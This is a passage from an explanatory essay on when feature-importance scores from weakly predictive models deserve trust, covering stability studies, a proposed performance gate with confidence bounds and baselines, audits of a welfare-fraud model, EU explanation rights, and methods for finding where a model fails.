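| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1,569 | Cases | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | Cases | No |
| Survival after chest surgery | 470 | Cases | No |
| Heart failure | 299 | Features | No |
| Heart abnormality | 267 | Features | Yes |
| Breast cancer | 198 | Features | No |

Only two differences were significant, and they were in opposite directions. Removing cases did less harm in the three largest datasets, which had more cases to spare, but six datasets are too few to establish a pattern. In every dataset, the rankings moved further from the original as performance fell.

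Lee and colleagues suspected that correlated features caused the mixed results, since removing one feature can change the importance of those correlated with it. They repeated the experiment on five of the datasets after deleting features highly correlated with others. Across four measures of stability per dataset, 16 of the 20 comparisons shifted in favour of removing features. This fits the earlier example, in which a feature gained importance because it was correlated with an unrecorded one.

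The real-data comparison has a more serious limitation. Nobody knows the true ranking for these patients, so Lee and colleagues used the ranking from a random forest trained on the full dataset as the reference. The forests with fewer features were trained on the same patients, so if they fit the same accidental patterns as the reference forest, the rankings will agree even when they are wrong. Similarly, an analyst who removed a few of the ten noise features from the earlier regression and refitted the model to the same 100 cases would find the remaining noise features in roughly the same order. The synthetic results are better evidence that a weak model can rank features correctly, because the true coefficients were known.

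Lee and colleagues also recommend testing whether neighbouring features have significantly different importance scores, instead of relying on the ranks alone. This is sensible, but their own tests treated the 100 bootstrap results from one dataset as separate observations. Drawing more bootstrap samples can make a chance difference between two features look significant.

### Weak predictions and reliable scores in brain imaging

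Tian and Zalesky tested the stability of model weights using brain scans of 400 unrelated young adults, with 70,500 connections between brain regions as features. They split the group into halves of 200, trained a model on each half, and compared the two models' weights. They repeated this 100 times with different groups.

Most of the standard models predicted cognitive scores modestly, with correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 between predicted and actual scores. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of weights always averaged below 0.3. Ridge regression predicted vocabulary-based intelligence with a correlation of 0.32, but the reliability of its weights was only 0.15. When it predicted sex, the correlation was 0.73 and the reliability rose to 0.34. Doubling the number of people helped only slightly. Dividing the brain into finer regions improved the predictions but made the weights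 less reliable, which suggested a trade-off between accuracy and reliability.

Chen and colleagues asked whether this trade-off was general or arose because the samples were too small. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from scans of 5,260 unrelated children, with 87,571 connections per child. They split the research sites into two halves in all 126 possible ways, with about 2,630 children in each half.

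Their main results use a score called the Haufe transform, the covariance between a feature and the model's predictions. Suppose one connection records a child's ability minus head motion, and another records only head motion. The sum of the two predicts ability perfectly, so both have a weight of 1. But the second connection is unrelated to ability, so its Haufe score is zero.

Kernel ridge regression predicts a child's score from those of children with similar scans. Its predictions were poor, with correlations averaging 0.16 for cognition and 0.07 for both personality and mental health. A correlation of 0.07 corresponds to about half a percent of the variance. The Haufe importance scores from separate groups of children still agreed moderately well, with an average split-half reliability of 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health.

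This is good evidence that a large sample can produce reliable scores from a weak model, but their reliability depends heavily on which score is used. The table shows the results for cognition.

| Algorithm | Prediction accuracy (correlation) | Reliability of Haufe scores | Reliability of the model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Linear ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
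| Lasso | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the reliability of the regression weights or, for the random forest, of a form of permutation importance. These scores were almost useless even with 2,630 children per half. The forest had only 100 shallow trees, which could use at most 1,500 of the 87,571 connections, so which ones it used depended heavily on chance. The lasso sets many weights to zero and can keep different members of a correlated group each time it is fitted. Haufe scores credit all the connections in such a group, which probably explains some of their reliability. A reliability of 0.75 is therefore better evidence for a broad pattern across the brain than for the rank of a particular connection.

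Across the 36 measures, accuracy and reliability rose together. With kernel ridge regression, the correlation between them was 0.78 for Haufe scores and 0.97 for the original weights. Every measure had the same number of children, so the differences in accuracy came mainly from how strongly each measure was related to the scans and how well it had been recorded. A simple formula shows why reliability would follow. If the features are independent, the noise has variance 1 and the true coefficients have variance $\tau^2$ among themselves, the expected correlation between the coefficients from two separate samples of $n$ cases is roughly

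$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1/n}$$

A stronger signal raises $\tau^2$ and improves both accuracy and reliability. A larger sample reduces $1/n$, so reliability can approach 1 even if the signal is weak.

Across algorithms, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and reliability. Linear ridge regression predicted cognition best but had less reliable Haufe scores than kernel ridge regression or the random forest. This comparison provides little evidence about models that predict well, because it included only four algorithms and their average accuracies ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 over all three domains. But both this comparison and the pattern across the 36 measures count against a universal trade-off between accuracy and reliability.

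### Why a reliable ranking can be wrong

Chen and colleagues also proved that reliability alone doesn't make importance scores correct. Let $f_G$ be the true scores, $f_S$ the scores estimated from a sample $S$, and $\bar f$ the average of $f_S$ over all possible samples. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_G-f_S\rVert^2=\lVert f_G-\bar f\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_S-\bar f\rVert^2$$

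This follows from writing the error $f_G-f_S$ as $(f_G-\bar f)-(f_S-\bar f)$ and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because $f_S-\bar f$ averages to zero. The remaining terms are the bias, which measures how far the method is from the truth on average, and the variance, which measures how much its scores change between samples.

A small error requires low variance because the bias can't be negative, but a model with low variance can still have a large error because its bias may be large. Chen and colleagues give the example of a regression that penalises large weights so strongly that all the weights shrink to zero. The weights are the same in every sample, but they are wrong. A straight-line model that misses a U-shaped effect of age has the same problem, and so does a model that attributes an unrecorded feature's effect to a correlated feature.

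Chen and colleagues equate low variance with high reliability, but an intraclass correlation also depends on how much the features differ from one another. With 10,000 cases, the coefficients of the ten noise features are all accurate, but their order is random, so the correlation between two samples is about zero. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to publish a ranking, but not for one who needs only the scores.

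The distinction between sample size and other causes of low accuracy also helps explain why two studies reached different results. Liu and Udell lowered accuracy by cutting the training data, and found that accuracy and stability were associated. Gan and colleagues found no general association when they refitted models on 100 random training samples from each of a range of datasets. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods did not have more stable rankings, and a method's rankings were not reliably more stable on the datasets it predicted better.

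Gan and colleagues compared different methods and datasets, so accuracy could vary for many reasons besides sample size. Their result is weaker evidence within a single dataset, where most methods had similar accuracy, leaving little variation to relate to stability. Still, on several datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed greatly in stability, so good predictions don't guarantee a stable ranking.

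### Whether accuracy must be close to 100%

Lai, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, propose a much stricter standard. They predicted which older patients with hip fractures in Hong Kong would stay in a rehabilitation hospital for more than 21 days. They concluded that when traditional statistics show no correlation, it is inappropriate to draw clinical conclusions from feature importance alone unless accuracy is "close to 100%".

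Lai and colleagues' first model, made of decision trees, had an AUC of 0.73. According to SHAP, its main features were the patient's residence before admission, walking ability, age and mental state. Their best model, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 79%. Its top four features were two indicators of which hospital had first treated the patient, the length of the stay there, and mental state. Lai and colleagues took this disagreement as a sign that importance scores are unreliable at accuracies of 0.7 to 0.8.

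Two models can disagree about feature importance for reasons other than low accuracy, such as dividing credit differently among correlated features. Gan and colleagues found that interpretation methods often disagreed on the same data even when predictions were strong. To measure stability, Lai and colleagues would have needed to refit each model on separate samples of patients.

They also cite Chen and colleagues as evidence that reliability is highly correlated with accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that correlation by comparing outcomes predicted from the same number of children. They proposed no accuracy threshold, and their Haufe scores reached a reliability of 0.75 with an average predictive correlation of 0.16.

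Lai and colleagues write that traditional statistics found no feature significantly correlated with length of stay. This claim is doubtful too, because their table of patient characteristics lists many p-values far below 0.05. Residence before admission, one of the main features in the first model, has a correlation of −0.27 with a long stay and a p-value of about $10^{-126}$.

Lai and colleagues are right that a high SHAP score doesn't establish a statistical association, and that doctors shouldn't base decisions on it alone. But near-perfect accuracy is the wrong requirement. When chance and unrecorded factors affect an outcome, even a model with the right coefficients falls well short of 100% accuracy, so the requirement would rule out the correct ranking from 50,000 cases in the three-feature example. It could also favour models that use leaked information. Lai and colleagues' features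 included the change in a patient's walking score between admission and discharge, which isn't known until discharge.

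## Setting the performance gate and reporting the result

A weak model with enough training cases can rank its features correctly, so a performance gate can't simply demand a high score. It has to stop models that have learned nothing, models that have learned no more than a much simpler one would, and models whose rankings change with every new sample. The clinic could require all of the following, and fix the details before anyone sees the test results:

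1. The model's AUC on held-out patients is significantly above 0.5 in a label-permutation test.
2. Its AUC is higher than that of a simple model by more than a chosen margin.
3. Models trained on separate groups of patients give similar rankings.

The chance test guards against overfitting and lucky test samples. A model that only identifies old patients would still pass it, so the clinic also needs a margin over a model that uses just age and sex. Neither condition would detect a leak such as the "old notes requested" column. For that, the clinic has to check when staff recorded each feature.

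In medicine, the simple model may be a risk score that doctors already use. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* (2026), a study from Vietnam, evaluated an established heart-failure score on the same metrics as its own models. It compared AUCs in pairs with the DeLong test, which allows for the fact that both models score the same patients. Their AUCs tend to rise and fall together, so the gain has a standard error of

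$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gain}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two AUCs. A high correlation makes a small gain easier to detect.

The required margin depends on the claim. If the clinic wants to say that its features carry information beyond age and sex, a small gain is enough, provided it is clearly above zero. If it wants doctors to act on the predictions, the gain must be large enough to improve their decisions.

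Stability needs its own condition because good predictions don't guarantee it. Gan and colleagues found that interpretations were notably less stable than predictions. In *SeqMaestro*, for example, Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish DNA segments where a gene-silencing mark returned quickly after a drug had suppressed it from segments where it returned slowly. Models that used only the base at each position had an AUC of 0.64, more than seven standard errors above chance on 1,158 held-out segments, but they yielded no stable features. The useful signal was how often a C was followed by a G anywhere in the segment, and this feature alone had an AUC of 0.84. The positional models could only approximate this frequency by giving a little weight to many positions, and which positions received weight was largely accidental.

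Saveliev and colleagues measured stability by refitting models on random halves of the data. These halves overlap, which makes rankings look more stable than they are. The clinic should therefore use two groups with no patients in common.

### A fixed cutoff or a lower confidence bound

Many researchers judge a model by a conventional cutoff. *Machine Learning for Predicting Colorectal Cancer‐Specific Mortality* (2026), which also reports SHAP rankings, counts an AUC of 0.70 or more as acceptable. Such a rule is simple and easy to fix in advance, but it doesn't account for the number of test cases. With ten positive and ten negative cases, a model no better than chance reaches 0.70 about 7% of the time. With 10,000 cases, a model whose true AUC is 0.65 would almost certainly fail, even though it predicts better than chance.

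A lower confidence bound takes the size of the test into account. The one-sided 95% bound is

$$L=\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}}-1.645\times\mathrm{SE}$$

and in repeated tests it lies below the true AUC about 95% of the time. The clinic can require $L$ to be above 0.5, and apply the same formula to the gain over the simple model.

This makes the gate hard to pass with a small test set. If the classes are equal in size, a model with a true AUC of 0.60 needs about 200 test cases for an 80% chance of a lower bound above 0.5, and one with a true AUC of 0.55 needs about 800. With a very large test set, even a trivial result can pass, since an AUC of 0.505 has a lower bound above 0.5 once there are about 36,000 cases. The required margin over a simple model is meant to prevent this.

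### Two classifiers with an AUC of 0.55

Failing the gate doesn't always mean that the clinic should discard the importance scores. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the model meets every condition, the clinic can report the scores as evidence about readmission.
- If it fails but somebody needs to know how it reaches its outputs, the clinic can report the scores as a description of the model only.
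- If it fails and nobody needs that description, the clinic should withhold the scores and report the failure.

Suppose two classifiers both have an AUC of 0.55. The clinic tested one on 100 patients and the other on 1,000, and each test had equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In each test, a model using only age and sex has an AUC of 0.51, and the correlation between its AUC and the classifier's is 0.6. The clinic has set the margin at 0.01.

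| | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the AUC | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| One-sided p-value against chance | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Lower bound for the AUC | 0.455 | 0.520 |
| Gain over the simple model | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Lower bound for the gain | −0.045 | 0.013 |
| Result before the stability check | Fails | Passes |

The gate treats these classifiers differently because the evidence for one is much stronger, whereas a fixed cutoff of either 0.54 or 0.60 would treat them the same.

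The classifier tested on 100 patients may still have learned something, since its true AUC could plausibly be as high as 0.64. The clinic should withhold its feature ranking for now and test the classifier on more patients. The other classifier narrowly beats both chance and the simple model based on age and sex. If that simple model had scored 0.54, the gain would have been 0.01 with a lower bound below zero, and the classifier would have failed.

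The classifier also has to pass the stability check, which depends on the number of training cases, not test cases. The three-feature model described earlier, which has a similar AUC, almost always ranks the strongest feature first when trained on 2,000 cases, but it reverses the other two about one time in six. The clinic could then name the leading feature and leave the order of the other two open. A stability requirement can therefore apply to each statement the clinic wants to make, not only to the whole ranking.

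### The preterm-birth challenge

*Microbiome preterm birth DREAM challenge* (Golob, Oskotsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that used an explicit performance gate. Teams trained models on bacteria in vaginal samples from 1,268 pregnancies to predict birth before 37 weeks in one task and before 32 weeks in the other. The organisers tested the models on 148 pregnancies from two unpublished studies. Of these pregnancies, 60 ended before 37 weeks and 13 before 32.

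The organisers chose AUC as the main metric at the outset and averaged it over 1,000 bootstrap samples of the test pregnancies. They examined feature importance only for models with an average AUC above 0.64 in the first task or 0.80 in the second. They included one model per team and required it to make a prediction in under ten seconds so that repeated shuffling was practical. Three models qualified in the first task and eight in the second.

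Golob and colleagues wanted to know what the best-performing models relied on, but they don't say why they chose their two cutoffs. The winning scores were 0.69 and 0.87, so a cutoff of 0.80 would have left no models to interpret in the first task. The cutoffs seem to have served mainly to select the top-scoring models.

Both were still well above chance for a single model. The formula for the standard error of an AUC puts 0.64 at 2.9 standard errors above 0.5 in the first task, and 0.80 at about 3.6 in the second. But the first task drew about 140 submissions. If all of them had been useless and independent, the chance that at least one reached 0.64 would have been roughly one in four. The equivalent chance for the second task would have been about 2%. Teams could also submit up to five models and see their scores on the test data as they went, which makes high scores somewhat less convincing.

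The gate did not require models to beat a simple model by a margin, although the organisers had built a baseline random forest and compared the teams' models with it. They also checked whether the leading models depended on how far into pregnancy each sample was taken. The winner of the first task still scored 0.69 without this information, but another leading team's model fell from 0.64 to 0.60, below the cutoff.

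A bigger weakness was the measure of importance. The organisers shuffled one feature at a time and counted it as important if the predictions changed at all, whether or not they got worse. Six models in the second task used the same set of 105 common bacterial groups. By this measure, 32 groups were important to all six models and the other 73 were important to five. Every group tested therefore counted as important to at least five models, which Golob and colleagues saw as notable agreement. The models that passed the gate could predict early birth, but this measure could barely separate the bacteria that helped them from those that didn't.

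### Weighting by performance in the social-anxiety study

In *Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder*, Bukhari, Rosenfield and colleagues (2025) tested their models against chance but didn't make importance scores conditional on the result. They predicted how much 157 patients would improve after 12 weekly group sessions, measured by the fall in each patient's score on the Liebowitz scale of social anxiety severity. They trained four algorithms on 1,000 random splits of the patients, then trained them again on shuffled outcomes for comparison.

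Lasso, ridge regression and extra trees (an ensemble of randomised decision trees) significantly beat the shuffled versions, but support vector regression did not. Bukhari and colleagues nevertheless computed SHAP values for all four and averaged them, giving the better-performing algorithms more weight. The last column of the table shows what the weights would be if they were proportional to the variance explained.

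| Algorithm | Median variance explained | 90% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 26.7% | 3.3% to 38.5% | 30% |
| Lasso | 24.1% | 0.4% to 36.8% | 27% |
| Extra trees | 21.4% | −26.8% to 41.4% | 24% |
| Support vector regression | 15.8% | −21.0% to 23.3% | 18% |

Weighting avoids the problem that a tiny difference in performance can decide whether a model counts, as happens with a cutoff. But the algorithm that failed the chance test would still contribute almost a fifth of the average. Weighting also can never lead to the conclusion that there is nothing to report. If each algorithm explained only 1% of the variance, each would have a weight of 25%, and the analyst would still get a full ranking.

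The study also shows why beating models trained on shuffled labels is not enough. An extra trees model that used only demographic information and psychiatric history explained a median of 1% of the variance, hardly better than predicting the average for everybody, yet its p-value was 0.001. This is probably because models trained on shuffled labels do worse than predicting the average, as the regression on ten noise features did, so a model can beat them without being useful.

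A simple baseline would have been especially informative here, because the starting score is part of the outcome. If scores before and after treatment have the same variance and a correlation of $r$, the starting score alone explains

$$\frac{1-r}{2}$$

of the variance in the change. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 25%, about as much as the best algorithms achieved. The study's own figures suggest that a straight line through the starting score explained 33% of the variance in the full sample. That figure isn't from held-out patients, but a line has so few parameters to fit that it would probably not drop much. Bukhari and colleagues say that the definition of the outcome may have favoured the starting score as a predictor. They also report that adding the scale's subscores and individual questions improved on the total alone. To justify interpreting 369 features, they would need to show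 that the full models also beat the straight line on held-out patients.

### A low score that passed and a higher one that failed

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) checked how well their model predicted before interpreting it, and accepted a very modest result. They were looking for genes whose combined effect on the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber differs from the sum of their separate effects. Using heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people, they trained a random forest to classify heart mass as high or low. Its balanced accuracy was 55%, higher than that of the other algorithms they tried.

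The classifier's 55% accuracy would mean little in a small study, but even with only 5,000 test cases it would be seven standard errors above chance. The researchers ranked genes and interactions only after checking this accuracy, using a score designed to favour stable results. All three interactions they identified involved the gene *CCDC141*. They later silenced pairs of genes in heart muscle cells grown from stem cells and found that two of these interactions affected cell size, which provided evidence that didn't depend on the model.

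*Evaluating clinical and neuroimaging predictors for cognitive-behavioral therapy outcome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Tochadse, Klawohn and colleagues, 2026) reported higher accuracy but no significant result. About half of the 119 patients were in remission after treatment. Models using all the clinical data predicted remission with a balanced accuracy of 64–66%, but none passed the permutation test.

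The significance test may have been too strict, because Tochadse and colleagues applied it to single folds of about 17 patients each. To be significant on 17 patients, a model has to classify 13 correctly, or 76%. An accuracy of 66% on all 119 patients would be much harder to attribute to luck, although the team also tried many combinations of algorithms, data and outcomes. The result is less encouraging when compared with simple predictors. Sex alone predicted remission with 59% accuracy, and patients with milder symptoms at the start needed less improvement to reach remission, which was defined as finishing below a fixed severity score.

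Tochadse and colleagues published SHAP charts anyway and warned readers that the rankings "should not be interpreted as evidence of clinically meaningful predictors". That warning is right for charts that describe a model. But in the same section they call the top rank of executive functioning in one model "a finding of potential clinical interest" and describe other features as among the more stable predictors. It is hard to see a ranking without trying to explain it, even after writing such a warning. Nobody was using these models to make decisions, so it would have been safer to leave the charts out.

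### Objections to a gate

The exact threshold is arbitrary, as most thresholds in statistics are. There is no deep reason to set the margin at 0.01 rather than 0.02, and a model just below the line hardly differs from one just above it. But having no threshold would allow feature importance charts from models that have learned nothing. The clinic can explain its choice and publish the AUC, its interval and the baseline's score so that readers can apply a different standard.

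A gate could also hide negative results, which the field already has too few of. Tochadse and colleagues cite a review by Vieira and colleagues in which machine learning predicted therapy outcomes for obsessive-compulsive disorder with an average accuracy of 76%, but larger studies found smaller effects. If researchers didn't publish studies that failed the gate, this bias would get worse. The gate should therefore apply only to the importance scores, and researchers should always publish the model's performance, even when it fails the gate.

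Withholding the scores can also cause problems for researchers who want to combine estimates from many small studies. If only the studies that pass report their estimates, the combined result will be too large. For example, suppose a feature's true coefficient is 0.10, each study estimates it with a standard error of 0.10, and only the significantly positive estimates are published. The published estimates will average about 0.22. Researchers can avoid this by depositing the coefficients and standard errors of failed models in a data archive for others to pool, without presenting them as a ranking.

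The most serious practical problem is that an analyst can keep trying models until one passes. If each of $m$ useless models has a 5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1-0.95^m$$

The table shows how quickly this grows, along with the AUC that the best of the useless models would reach on average.

| Models tried | Chance of a false pass | Best AUC, 100 test cases | Best AUC, 1,000 test cases |
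|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Models tested on the same patients tend to get similar scores, so the actual risk is usually lower than this. The risk is still far above 5% if the models differ a lot. Changing the features, the outcome or the rules for excluding patients also counts as another attempt.

The easiest remedy is for the analyst to write down the metric, the baseline, the margin, the stability measure and the rule for choosing the model before looking at the test data. The Vietnamese heart-failure study specified in advance that it would use SHAP on the algorithm with the best cross-validated AUC in the training data. That was the random forest, which also had the highest AUC on the independent test set. Choosing on the training data leaves the test set for a single, fair check. But a rule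 for choosing the best model would select one even if all of them performed at chance, so it can't serve as a performance gate.

If the analyst has already compared several models on the test data, the chosen model needs to be tested on new data. The clinic can wait for another group of patients to leave hospital, follow them for a month and test the model once. A useless model then has a 5% chance of passing, however many others the clinic tried. If new patients aren't available, the clinic can repeat the entire search in every round of the permutation test, as Alve did, or divide the 5% level by the number of attempts. For 20 attempts on 100 patients, dividing the level raises the AUC needed to pass from about 0.60 to 0.66.

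None of this helps if the attempts are spread across different research groups. Suppose 20 groups each test one useless model, correctly and only once. On average, one will pass. If the other 19 don't publish, readers see one convincing chart and no failures. Groups can correct that impression only by publishing the models that fail the gate.

### Reporting a failure and reviewing a chart

A report of a failed gate should state the rule, the result and what remains uncertain. For the classifier tested on 100 patients, the clinic could write:

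> We planned to report feature importance only if the model predicted readmission better than chance and better than age and sex alone. Its AUC on 100 held-out patients was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.66, p = 0.19), so we do not report a feature ranking. However, this test was too small to rule out a useful model.

If somebody needs a description of the model, the warning belongs in the chart's title or caption, because people often copy charts without the surrounding text. It could read "How this model uses its features; not evidence about the causes or predictors of readmission." *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder* (2026), which does interpret its model, similarly states that SHAP values show how the fitted model used its features and don't establish causes of mood changes or validated biomarkers.

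*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) would make the provider responsible for such statements. Its proposed cards accompany an explanation and state what the reader can and can't conclude from it. A card for SHAP shows how much the values vary among similar patients and whether the chart reflects how the prediction would change with, say, age. These checks concern the model's behaviour, not its accuracy. A linear regression fitted to ten noise features would do very well on these checks, because its SHAP values follow each feature exactly. The card would need an extra line giving the model's held-out performance.

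The same gap appears in the ten-item reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The checklist requires a description of the model, the features and the explanation method, along with sanity checks and measures of faithfulness or stability, but no measure of how well the model predicts new cases. In the worked example, a credit-risk model meets all ten requirements without an AUC or any other measure of accuracy.

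A reviewer who comes across an importance chart should therefore look for the following:

- The model's score on held-out cases, with a confidence interval and the number of cases in each class.
- The score of a simple model on the same cases.
- A significance test that covers the whole procedure, including feature selection and tuning.
- The number of models, outcomes and feature sets the researchers tried, and whether they chose the one in the chart before seeing its test score.
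- For permutation importance, confirmation that the researchers shuffled held-out cases.
- Scores in their original units for every feature, not just percentage shares for the top ten.
- Evidence that the ranking is similar in separate samples, or at least intervals wide enough to show which neighbouring features could change places.
- Wording that doesn't turn "the model relied on age" into "age drives readmission".

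It also helps to compare each feature's importance with its importance when the labels are shuffled. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* reports each feature's share of the total importance, its share with shuffled labels, and the ratio of the two. A ratio near 1 means that the feature's share is about what it would be from noise. The study uses five shuffles, which is enough to expose a feature that scores highly whatever the labels are, but too few for a significance test because the p-value could never be below 1/6.

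## Explaining weak models already in use, and gating single predictions

A model that fails the performance gate sometimes still needs explaining, because developers have to repair it or an organisation already uses it to make decisions about people. The explanation should appear next to the model's error rate, so that readers don't mistake a description of the model for evidence about the world.

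### Debugging, audits and appeals

Suppose the clinic's model had an AUC of 0.90 in development but only 0.52 on newly discharged patients. If the leaky "old notes requested" column is at the top of the importance chart, it probably caused the gap. The developers can remove the column, retrain the model and check whether the two scores are now close. A rule against explaining failed models would keep them from seeing the chart.

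Auditors need explanations of bad models even more than developers do. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, examined a model that Rotterdam used between 2017 and 2021 to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The model scored about 30,000 people on 315 variables, and the city investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year, sometimes with home visits. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection, so if 10 in 100 randomly chosen recipients had broken the rules, about 15 in 100 of those the model chose would have. An AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve called it "essentially random guessing". Withholding explanations because the model performed poorly would have hidden how the city chose people to investigate.

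To test the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared each person's two scores. The test requires no fraud outcomes, so it works however inaccurate the model is. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch. These results don't show that any of these groups commits more fraud. Lighthouse Reports had no accuracy figures for separate groups, and could run the test only on training data that did not represent all recipients. Rotterdam has not used the model since the beginning of 2022, according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register.

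People affected by a decision may also have a legal right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the resulting judgment, says that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Giving them the algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell them how different data would have changed the result.

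The EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. These explanations cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*. The Act became generally applicable in August 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that lawmakers postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until December 2027. It is therefore unclear how much people can use the new right before then.

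Neither the press release nor the wording of the right mentions error rates, but someone challenging a decision needs them. A patient who didn't get a follow-up call could receive this:

> The model gave you a low score, mainly because of your age. It would have recommended a call if you had been over 75. The model is hardly better than choosing patients at random. Of every 100 patients who come back to hospital, it selects about 11 for a call, and a random choice would select 10.

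The figures are for a clinic that calls the top tenth of patients, using a model with an AUC of 0.52 and normally distributed scores. The last two sentences give the patient a better reason to object than the sentence about age does.

### Finding where a model fails

A model can pass a performance threshold overall and still be useless for some of the people it scores. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022) presents a method for finding the groups in which a classifier does badly. In an example with ten cases and one feature, $z$, the classifier's accuracy is 0.6 overall, but 0.4 for the five cases where $z$ is below zero and 0.8 for the other five.

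PERFEX searches for such divisions with a decision tree, using labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on:

1. Take one feature and one of its values, and divide the cases into those at or below that value and those above it.
2. Calculate the classifier's performance in each group.
3. Repeat this for every value of every feature, and keep the division with the largest difference in performance, provided that both groups are big enough.
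4. Divide each of the two groups in the same way, until the tree reaches a set depth or the groups become too small.

PERFEX builds a decision tree whose splits separate good performance from bad, rather than separating the classes as an ordinary tree does. It can use any performance measure, including measures like precision that can't be calculated for a single case.

The minimum group size matters because small groups differ by luck. In the ten-case example, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 0.4 and 0.8 about half the time. Walraven and colleagues derive the minimum from the width $D$ of the confidence interval for a group's accuracy:

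$$n=\frac{z^2}{D^2}$$

Here $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence, not the feature in the example. An interval 0.1 wide requires $1.96^2/0.1^2\approx 384$ cases. Their experiments allowed groups as small as 100 cases, for which the interval is about 0.2 wide, or ten percentage points either way.

Even that calculation is too generous, because PERFEX picks the largest gap it can find. If a classifier is right 60% of the time everywhere, the largest accuracy gap among ten unrelated ways to divide 200 cases in half will be about 13 points. The groups therefore need to be checked on new cases. Walraven and colleagues did this for five kinds of classifier on five datasets. The table shows four of the results. The last column is the average difference between a group's accuracy on the cases used to build the tree and its accuracy on new cases.

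| Task and classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Best group | Average difference on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation, random forest | 95% | 89% | 99% | 1 point |
| Room occupancy, logistic regression | 82% | 21% | 99% | 4 points |
| Abalone, support vector machine | 54% | 32% | 84% | 6 points |
| Contraceptive choice, nearest neighbours | 48% | 36% | 62% | 10 points |

The differences are mostly small compared with the gaps between groups, though less so for contraceptive choice. The occupancy result also helps with debugging. With two classes, 21% accuracy is far worse than guessing, which suggests that logistic regression was too simple for part of the data. A random forest on the same task was 80% accurate in its worst group.

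In a case study, a random forest trained on 40,266 Dutch trips predicted how people travelled with 91% accuracy overall. But in one group of 4,163 trips, which would take more than half an hour by public transport but no more than about half an hour by bicycle, it recognised only 7% of the public transport journeys. A transport planner who saw only the overall accuracy would not expect this.

SHAP and LIME do not give this warning. Walraven and colleagues trained a random forest on two overlapping classes with two features. Its overall accuracy was 0.76, but PERFEX found a region where it was only 0.51. The team then selected cases in that region where the forest was wrong but gave its chosen class a score of at least 0.8. For these cases, both SHAP and LIME rated one feature much more important than the other. A doctor using such a model would see a confident prediction with an apparently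 clear reason, even though the model is right only about half the time for similar patients.

The irregular shape of the boundary between the forest's two predictions caused this. Near the boundary, a small change in one feature could affect the output much more than a change in the other, and the explanations reflected this correctly. The demonstration shows that a clear explanation can accompany a prediction from a region where the model fails. The team looked only at confident mistakes, so we can't tell from it whether explanations of correct predictions look different.

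### Withholding explanations of uncertain predictions

PERFEX needs enough labelled cases in each group. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) proposes a check that needs no label for the case being checked. It uses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine what the model should predict, rather than from randomness in the outcome.

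Suppose the clinic trains 20 versions of its model on different bootstrap samples. For one patient, the versions all predict a risk between 14% and 16%. For another, they range from 5% to 40%, so the prediction depends heavily on which patients happened to be in the training data. The measure of uncertainty is the variance of these predictions:

$$U(x)=\mathrm{Var}_m\bigl[f_m(x)\bigr]$$

where $f_m(x)$ is the prediction of version $m$ for patient $x$. Mikriukov and colleagues used 20 bootstrap versions for logistic regression and the separate trees for a random forest. For neural networks, they ran the same model 50 times with random parts switched off. Boosted trees offer no cheap equivalent, so the team trained a random forest on the same data and used its uncertainty instead, which may be misleading where the two models disagree.

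The software compares $U(x)$ with a threshold. Below it, the case gets an ordinary explanation. Above it, the software can either defer the explanation, so that the user gets none, or switch to a costlier method. Deferring saves computation. If estimating uncertainty takes $m$ runs of the model, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the software defers a share $\nu$ of cases, the cost relative to explaining everything is

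$$q=\frac{m}{d}+(1-\nu)$$

With 50 runs for uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half the cases deferred, the cost is 0.01 + 0.5, or 51% of the original.

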